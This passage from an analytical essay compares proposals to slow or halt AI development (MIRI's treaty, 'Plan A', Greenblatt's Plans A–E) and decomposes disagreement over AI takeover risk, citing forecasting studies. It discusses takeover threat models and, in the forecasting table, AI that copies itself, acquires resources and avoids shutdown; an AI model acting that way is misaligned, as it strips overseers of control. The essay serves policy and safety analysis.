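- The United States and China lead a coalition that other countries can join.
- Nobody may use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model, and smaller runs above 10^22 operations need monitoring. California's law, by comparison, starts to ask large developers for safety plans at 10^26, a hundred times the level at which the treaty would ban training altogether.
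- Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips has to keep it in a registered facility, open to inspection. That many chips cost less than a million dollars, so the rule would reach universities and small companies.
- Governments ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to enforce.
- Members can impose sanctions on a country that goes ahead anyway, and can disable its facilities as a last resort.

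People could keep using today's AI for ordinary purposes. The halt would have no set end date and would last until development could continue without the danger. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

### Whether an agreement could last

Alexander's main reason for not going slower than Plan A is that agreements fall apart. In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years in practice. One participant in the online discussion of Plan A reported that AI agreements often break down in war games too. War games are weak evidence because the players know that nobody will die, but they test an agreement against people trying to get around it.

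An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, a 28% chance of lasting 25, and an 8% chance of lasting 50. If the yearly risk is 2%, the chance of lasting 25 years rises to 60%. A plan that needs the agreement to last 25 years is therefore a reasonable bet at a yearly risk of 2% but a poor one at 5%. Alexander's examples suggest the higher risk, but he could also have chosen the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970.

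Alexander gives two more reasons for hurrying. First, the planners assume that China would hide the missing 1.5% of its chips and use them to build a dangerous military AI, which they estimate would take more than a decade. Second, he and Yudkowsky both warn that better chips and algorithms will let smaller and smaller developers build dangerous models, until inspectors can't find them all. MIRI's ban on research is meant to delay this.

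A reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion wanted to go further and restrict what AI researchers may tell one another, as the US government does with nuclear weapons. China and the United States would also place inspectors in each other's laboratories. Another participant objected that if somebody discovered a way to build superintelligence with very few chips, both governments would know the method, and either could run such a system in secret. The agreement would then survive only if each government feared misaligned AI enough to hold back even if the other might not, which requires much more conviction than accepting inspections.

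### Whether a halt is harder to win

It is easier to persuade governments to accept a controlled slowdown than the halt MIRI proposes, because a slowdown offers them new benefits from AI, while a halt offers safety and the AI they already have. Alexander describes cured diseases, very fast economic growth and a yearly payment to every citizen, along with a share of the technology for China and access to the models for other countries.

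But Plan A would be harder to run than a halt. Inspectors would have to tell permitted training just below the ceiling from forbidden training just above it, whereas under a halt any large training run would be a violation. Two rival governments would also have to agree repeatedly on when to raise the ceiling. Both proposals need much of the same monitoring, including chip tracking and foreign inspectors, so by the time the United States and China were ready to accept Plan A, they would already have overcome many of the obstacles to a halt.

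A Plan A co-author said in the AI Futures Project's discussion that a much longer delay, which the scenario calls "Plan S", might be the better choice. So the two camps disagree more about what governments could sustain than about what would be desirable.

They also disagree about whether current alignment work is promising. The case for pausing at genius-level AI in the mid-2030s is that those systems will be similar enough to today's for current methods to work tolerably well, and that people can get useful research out of them even if the methods don't. If that's right, ten years might be plenty. A reader in the same discussion put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control at 98% if the leading companies continue anything like their present research. Someone who believes that would see working on alignment with systems of the same kind as part of the danger.

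Another participant thought we might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from understanding how to land on the moon. The participant wanted to use a long delay to make people more intelligent, so that wiser generations could decide what to build. The author who replied doubted that most people would accept such changes even within 60 years. If the author is right, making people more intelligent is a weak reason for a 25-year halt, though it might support a much longer one.

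### Dry tinder

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, makes a different objection in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A holds back software but lets the number of chips grow enormously. Forethought compares this to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden structures. If the agreement fails, whoever restarts the race will have far more chips than anyone had in 2030.

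The fear is of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software, which makes them better at improving it further. The planners estimate that ten times as much computing power would make this about five times faster. Suppose it would have taken a year in 2030:

| When the agreement fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
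| 2030 | The same | The same | One year |
| 2033 | About 100 times as much | About 25 times faster | Two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times as much | About 600 times faster | Less than a day |

Software advances would also accumulate under Plan A. Companies could keep inventing new algorithms but would have to publish them, and the governments would then forbid the dangerous ones. A country that cheated could immediately use the best of the forbidden algorithms. Each country would know that the other could do this, so each would be tempted to do it first.

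Forethought points out that how much this matters depends on what would have happened without a plan. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone has little to lose from a faster one, but someone who puts the risk at 10% and doubts an explosion would have happened at all could reasonably conclude that Plan A makes things worse.

Plan A addresses the problem with an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working without regular coded messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's chips before an intelligence explosion had gone far.

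Forethought has three doubts about whether Plan A could be enforced. First, inspectors might need days to detect cheating, which would be too long if the intelligence explosion takes two weeks or less. Second, the cheating country might have troops ready to defend its data centres, or might copy its models elsewhere before losing them. The third and most serious doubt is whether a government would carry out the punishment. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it strikes first. Under Plan A, China would have to strike first to punish American cheating, and it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild. A government would be choosing to wreck most of both countries' economies because of a danger that many of its citizens might not believe in.

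Forethought suggests leaving the decision to highly reliable AI systems that would bomb the data centres automatically. That would make the threat more credible. But it would also give AI systems control of weapons during the same years that Plan A keeps AI under guard because nobody is sure it can be trusted.

The essay's other suggestion is to stop making more chips and let software improve slowly. One drawback is that new software is easier to steal than a data centre, so secret projects would benefit. Another is that smaller models may reason in ways that people can't read, whereas large ones could do the same work in plain language. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but it would let software improve first, because governments could add chips later and would find it very hard to destroy existing ones. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion had a similar idea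 and thought that heavy restrictions on chips might by themselves provide 15 to 30 more years.

MIRI's proposed halt would restrict research as well as training, so fewer unused advances would build up for developers to exploit if the halt collapsed. It would need to limit chip production too, or the jump in AI capabilities after a collapse in 20 years could be just as sudden as after a halt on training alone.

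Forethought's remaining worry, a political one, is that Plan A would bring China almost level with the United States in chips and fully level in algorithms, so China would start any new race in a much stronger position. Bessent's remarks in November show that the US government is far from accepting that.

### Why the least trusting people ask for the most

Yudkowsky wrote a book about why governments and hospitals couldn't get the right formula to sick babies. He also wants governments to stop AI development worldwide, and his colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty under which inspectors would monitor every sizeable group of AI chips. These positions are consistent, because he can ask governments to act without expecting them to do it.

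Suppose a pessimist and a moderate agree that a campaign for a slowdown has a 20% chance of succeeding and a campaign for a halt only 5%. They differ about what each outcome would achieve:

| Chance of avoiding takeover | No agreement | Slowdown | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 2% | 10% | 70% |
| Moderate | 70% | 90% | 95% |

For the pessimist, campaigning for a slowdown gives an overall chance of 3.6% and campaigning for a halt gives 5.4%, so the halt is the better choice even though it will probably never happen. For the moderate, the slowdown is better, at 74% compared with about 71% for the halt. Both have the same low opinion of governments, but the pessimist asks for more because he thinks anything less would fail.

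Low trust in government can also be a reason to prefer a halt. If officials can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one, a ban on all large training runs requires less judgement from them than a ceiling they have to keep adjusting. Even a government that handles details badly may be able to enforce a ban by counting chips.

This reasoning assumes that a failed campaign for a halt does no harm. If the campaign split the people who want to restrain AI, or persuaded companies that every safety rule was the first step towards a ban, the 20% chance of a slowdown would fall. The pessimist would lose very little, since he expects a slowdown to fail anyway, but the moderate would lose a good deal. A badly enforced halt could also push AI development into secret military laboratories, where nobody would hear of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

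## How much of the gap in risk estimates the institutional forecast explains

A pessimist and a moderate can disagree about institutions, the technology or, most often, both. A short formula helps separate these two disagreements.

### The formula

A forecaster starts by listing the ways institutions might respond to the danger, from a long international slowdown to almost nothing. She gives each response a probability. Then she estimates the conditional risk, meaning how likely takeover would be if institutions responded in that way. She multiplies the two numbers for each response and adds up the results:

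P(takeover) = Σ P(response) × P(takeover | response)

The symbol Σ means "add up over every response on the list", and the vertical bar means "given". The responses must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%.

P(response) is the institutional forecast. P(takeover | response) is the conditional risk, which depends mainly on technical difficulty and takeoff speed.

### Five levels of political will

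Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives unusually explicit estimates of conditional risk. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, describes five situations with less and less political will, and therefore less and less lead time for safety work:

- Plan A: strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work, while AI improves slowly and under control. The AI Futures Project's slowdown until 2040 has the same name and a similar length.
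- Plan B: the US government secures one to three years.
- Plan C: the leading company is two to nine months ahead and spends its lead on safety. It tries to hand over to AI systems quickly, even if the handover is "janky".
- Plan D: the company as a whole shows little interest, but a small team inside it gets a limited amount of computing power. The team tries to extract useful research from the AI systems and to prepare a handover that is plausibly safe.
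- Plan E: almost nobody is making an effort, so the priority is to build political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Two people who accept both figures could be as much as 68 points apart, if one is certain of Plan A and the other of Plan E. But neither could put the risk above 75%, however little they expected of companies and governments. Yudkowsky's estimate is much closer to 100%, so low expectations of institutions can't fully explain it. He must also think takeover is more likely than Greenblatt does under the same plan.

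Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies more than on governments. This advice makes the most sense if he doubts that governments will do much more. If so, he is fairly hopeful about what a serious effort could achieve but much less hopeful that anyone will make one.

### One gap, two answers

A simplified example, in which institutions respond either well or poorly, shows how much of the gap between a moderate's and a pessimist's risk estimates their institutional forecasts could explain. The moderate's risk estimates for the two responses, 7% and 75%, are Greenblatt's. All the other inputs are invented.

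| | Chance of a good response | Risk after a good response | Risk after a poor response | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 50% | 7% | 75% | 41% |
| Pessimist | 5% | 60% | 98% | 96.1% |

The moderate's and the pessimist's risk estimates are 55.1 percentage points apart. If the moderate adopted the pessimist's 5% confidence in institutions but kept her own view of the technology, her estimate would rise from 41% to 71.6%. On this calculation, the institutional forecast explains 30.6 points, or 56% of the gap.

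Suppose instead that she changes her mind about the technology first. If she adopts the pessimist's conditional risks but keeps her own institutional forecast of 50%, her estimate rises to 79%. Adopting his forecast as well raises it by only another 17.1 points, or 31% of the gap.

The two answers differ because the effect of a forecast about institutions depends on how much a good response would reduce the risk. The moderate and the pessimist are 45 points apart on the chance of a good response. She thinks such a response would cut the risk by 68 points, so their disagreement about its chance accounts for 30.6 points of risk (45% of 68). He thinks it would cut the risk by 38 points, which gives 17.1. The 13.5-point difference comes from the two disagreements acting together, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. Averaging the two answers gives a single figure of 43% of the gap,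 but the range is more informative.

The result also depends on how people measure the gap. One measure is the proportional change in the estimated chance of survival. If the moderate adopts the pessimist's institutional forecast before his view of the technology, her estimate falls by roughly half, from 59% to 28.4%. If she adopts his view of the technology first, the forecast then cuts her estimate by more than four-fifths, from 21% to 3.9%. By this measure, the forecast matters more to someone who already shares the pessimist's view of the technology. He thinks a good response would make survival twenty times as likely, raising it from 2% to 40%, while for her the improvement is less than fourfold. A pessimist can therefore care intensely about what governments do, even though no likely change in their behaviour would bring his estimate close to a moderate's.

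The moderate's 50% chance of a good response is the most questionable number in the example. Very few events in 2026 suggest that a ten-year international slowdown is as likely as not. If she gave a good response only a 20% chance, her total would be 61%, and the institutional forecast would explain between 16% and 29% of the smaller gap.

Considering only two responses is also misleading. With conditional risks of 7% and 75%, someone could reach a total of 20% only by giving the ten-year slowdown an 81% chance. Hardly any moderate believes that. A moderate with a total of 20% more likely thinks that a few months or a couple of years would already help a great deal, or that the risk is well below 75% even if nobody makes an effort. An interviewer would have to ask about the intermediate responses, where most of the probability likely lies, to find out which.

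### Why ten years might not help much

The pessimist's 60% risk after a good response could have two explanations. One is that the technical plan has too many ways to fail. A critic of DeepMind's 2025 safety plan counted eight conditions that all had to hold, and said there were many more. If eight independent conditions are each 90% likely, there is a 43% chance that they all hold and a 57% chance that the plan fails. More time would help most if researchers used it to develop a second plan without the same weaknesses. With two independent plans, each with a 43% chance of working, there would be a 68% chance that at least one works.

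The other explanation is that institutions would waste the ten years. Greenblatt's levels describe the amount of political will and the time it provides, but not how well people use that time. If good institutions turn 60% of their time into useful safety work and poor ones turn 10%, as in the earlier comparison of fast and slow takeoffs, ten years could yield six years of useful work or one. A pessimist might accept Greenblatt's view of the technology and still put the risk under Plan A far above 7%.

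In that case, the calculation above attributes to technology some of the gap that is due to institutions. Suppose the pessimist would lower his 60% to 30% if he expected governments and companies to use the time competently. His total would fall by only 1.5 points, because he gives the slowdown a 5% chance of happening. The same change would lower the total by 15 points for someone who gave it a 50% chance. Doubts about competence hardly affect the estimate of a person who expects no serious effort, which may be why pessimists spend more time arguing about political will than about competence.

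To separate competence from technical difficulty properly, a forecaster could define each response by the amount of useful safety work it produces. Ten wasted years would then count as a poor response. But people find it much easier to picture a ten-year treaty than six years of useful work.

Conditional risk also differs from the effect of a response. Governments might agree to a long slowdown only after AI systems had behaved too badly to ignore. A slowdown would then tend to happen when alignment was unusually hard, so the risk after it would look high even if it had helped enormously. Or governments might agree mainly when takeoff was slow. The world would then have been safer anyway, and the slowdown would look more effective than it was. Conditional risk is enough for estimating the total risk, but someone deciding whether to campaign for a treaty needs to know the treaty's effect.

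### The lead-time curve

Supporters of a controlled slowdown have suggested a more precise way to compare views of the technology. Each expert would draw a curve showing how the chance of successful alignment changes with the years of lead time that people spend on safety. The curve would leave out the chance that an agreement collapses after six years, which belongs to the institutional forecast because it concerns how much lead time people actually get.

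Two sets of figures show how much the shape of the curve matters. The moderate's chances of avoiding takeover, 25% under Plan E and 93% under Plan A, come from Greenblatt, and the other figures are invented. The pessimist here is more extreme than the one in the last example.

| Lead time | Moderate's chance of success | Extreme pessimist's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 25% | 2% |
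| Two years | 60% | 3% |
| Ten years | 93% | 5% |
| Thirty years | 96% | 70% |

The moderate gains 35 points from the first two years and only 3 from the last twenty, so she has good reason to care whether the leading company would use its lead for safety, or whether the US government could secure an extra year. The extreme pessimist gains 3 points from the first ten years and 65 from the next twenty. By his estimates, a company that gave up a six-month lead would barely help, and a ten-year international slowdown would not help much more.

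If he becomes 45 percentage points more confident that governments would organise a ten-year slowdown rather than do almost nothing, his risk estimate falls by 1.35 points. If he becomes 45 points more confident in a thirty-year halt instead, it falls by 30.6 points. When no realistic lead time is enough, the only question about institutions that still matters much is whether governments would be willing to halt AI development for decades.

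The moderate may well agree with the extreme pessimist about that. If both give a thirty-year halt a 1% chance, the possibility of a halt lowers the pessimist's risk estimate by less than a percentage point, and their shared forecast doesn't explain why they disagree. Their disagreement comes almost entirely from the shape of the curve.

Some people want to prepare for strict measures even at such low odds. The reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* who wanted to restrict what AI researchers may tell one another conceded that the political will for this didn't exist, but still thought people should put most of their energy into preparing for unlikely futures in which they get lucky, which card players call "playing to our outs". The reader thought one of the most likely ways to get lucky was for enough political will to appear quickly, and that someone would then need a plan strict enough to work.

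Supporters of the slowdown said they were trying to survey views of the curve among the researchers whose judgement they most respected, but they don't appear to have published any results. One supporter expected years or decades of lead time to be substantially better than none, and thought people should give up on a slowdown only if they believed a very strong version of the claim that current alignment plans are doomed. The extreme pessimist in the table does believe this. A survey limited to people the organisers respect might include few such pessimists, and would then measure differences among moderates more than the gap this formula is meant to explain.

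The respondents would also need to agree on whether the lead time includes safety research by very capable AI systems. Supporters of a slowdown want to use these systems for safety research, but many supporters of a halt consider that too dangerous. Ten years of research with millions of these systems might achieve more than thirty years without them. If each side drew a curve without settling this, the horizontal axes would measure different things.

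### What happened when forecasters compared views

The most careful attempt to measure what lies behind disagreements about AI risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It reports on a project that brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events.

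Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could describe the other's arguments well.

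The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and chose the most promising for forecasting. Nearly all the chosen questions would have an answer by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would consider the risk if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how much closer the answer should bring a sceptic and a concerned participant on average, using all 121 possible pairs. They used a logarithmic scale, which gives extra weight to changes between very small probabilities.

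The table shows the question that narrowed the gap between the groups the most, followed by several questions about governments. The probabilities are group medians, and the last column gives the result for the median pair. A negative figure means the answer should leave the pair further apart.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens | Concerned group's risk if it doesn't | Share of the gap closed |
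|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 22.8% | 5.35% |
| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 18.9% | 2.11% |
| AI regulation | 36% | 50% | 18% | 27.8% | 0.05% |
| The US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% | 21% | −0.03% |
| A well-funded international AI safety body includes the US and China | 25% | 15% | 17% | 22.2% | −0.93% |
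| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 21.8% | −1.48% |
| A set of policies named after Luke Muehlhauser | 65% | 15% | 20% | 22.9% | −7.10% |

Learning the answer to even the best of these questions should close only about a twentieth of the gap, mainly because the concerned participants would worry slightly less if evaluators found nothing. Answers to the policy questions should close almost none of it. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that the institutional forecast explains little of the gap.

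However, an unlikely event can score badly even if it would make the world much safer, because the study measures how informative an answer is likely to be. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 9% after an international pause and almost 22% without one, a bigger drop than regulation or the Muehlhauser policies would bring. But these participants gave a pause only a 5% chance, so they mostly expected to learn that it hadn't happened, which would barely change their estimates.

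The negative scores arise from how the researchers weighted each outcome, which was by a compromise between the pair's own probabilities. If a concerned participant gives the Muehlhauser policies a 65% chance and a sceptic gives them 15%, the compromise is about 36%. Lowering the probability from 65% to 36% raises the concerned participant's risk estimate, because that person had already counted on the policies. The sceptic's estimate hardly moves, so the gap widens.

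In the same figures, the concerned participants thought government action was more likely than the sceptics did on four of the five policy questions. Their median chance that the United States would require testing was 80%, compared with the sceptics' 10%. More than three years later, testing for the US government was still voluntary. Expecting governments to do nothing therefore doesn't explain why the concerned group was more worried. Its members may have expected governments to act because they expected AI to become frightening.

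Three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates because of how institutions were behaving. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination and a slowdown now looked more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and admitted having mostly left society's response out of the original estimate. These are only three people, but they show that a forecast of how institutions will respond can change a risk estimate a lot, and that someone can produce a careful estimate without really making that forecast.

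### What a disaster would change

Sceptics said that they distrusted long theoretical arguments and would take real demonstrations of danger more seriously. But even a disaster would leave most of their estimates far below the concerned group's. A single warning shot would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 0.25%. Two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people would raise it to 1.3%, about a fifteenth of the concerned group's final 20%. When participants answered a quicker version of the question about two disasters, the sceptics' median rose only to 0.32%.

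A small change in someone's risk estimate can come with a large change in the policies they support. One sceptic said even a 1% risk was high, and another thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. A government full of such sceptics might act decisively after a disaster while still thinking the pessimists' estimates were too high.

The concerned group's answers about the same two disasters were less consistent. In the quick version, where participants spent about ten minutes on each question, their median estimate was 37% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't. In the longer version, which took about an hour, their median estimate if the disasters happened was 17%, well below that 23%. With so few participants, the difference could partly be chance. But it is also consistent with real uncertainty about whether such disasters would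 be bad news, because they reveal how dangerous AI is, or good news, because they finally make governments act.

Participants had a similar problem with the question about evaluators. One concerned participant thought that discovering dangerous abilities would make a good policy response more likely but would also mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, and couldn't tell which effect was stronger. A sceptic expected people to respond to such a discovery by strengthening their safeguards, and complained that AI experts underestimate how many safeguards there will be and how much good an imperfect one can do. The two could draw different conclusions from the same evaluators' report because they expect different things of institutions.

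### Sceptics are not moderates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists four important sources of disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how adequately society will respond. It doesn't quantify how much each contributes. Forecasts on one longer-term question suggest that society's response may matter. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. However, the question covered both deliberate restraint and other reasons for not using it widely, such as high costs.

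A more basic limitation in comparing pessimists with moderates is that the study probably included no pessimists. The concerned participants began with estimates from 4% to 65%, and their final median of 20% matches the figure Shah gave in 2022 for an early arrival of AGI. Most of them were moderates, and they were arguing with people who thought the risk was tiny. The study also counted only human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization as an existential catastrophe, so an AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would not have counted. One concerned participant moved some probability from extinction to that kind of outcome.

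The formula explains why questions about policy had so little effect on the sceptics. Their median estimate was 0.10% with AI regulation and 0.14% without it. Going from complete confidence in regulation to none would raise a sceptic's estimate by only about 0.04 percentage points. Because the sceptics think the danger is tiny whatever governments do, their opinion of governments can't explain much of a 20-point gap.

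Regulation made a much bigger difference to the risk estimates of the concerned participants, who put the risk at 18% with it and almost 28% without it. If two people accepted both figures but differed by 45 points on the chance of regulation, their risk estimates would be about four points apart. That is far less than the 30.6 points in the worked example, because ordinary regulation by 2030 is a much weaker response than ten years of international cooperation. The study had no question about a response that strong, and the closest it included was the six-month pause, which is a twentieth as long.

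The researchers were also exploring a measure of how far the concerned group would change its mind if the sceptics were right about the chance of each event. The moderate in the worked example does something similar when she adopts the pessimist's forecast but keeps her own view of the technology. Pessimists and moderates could swap forecasts in the same way, but each side would first have to say how much safer it thinks a strong response would make the world.
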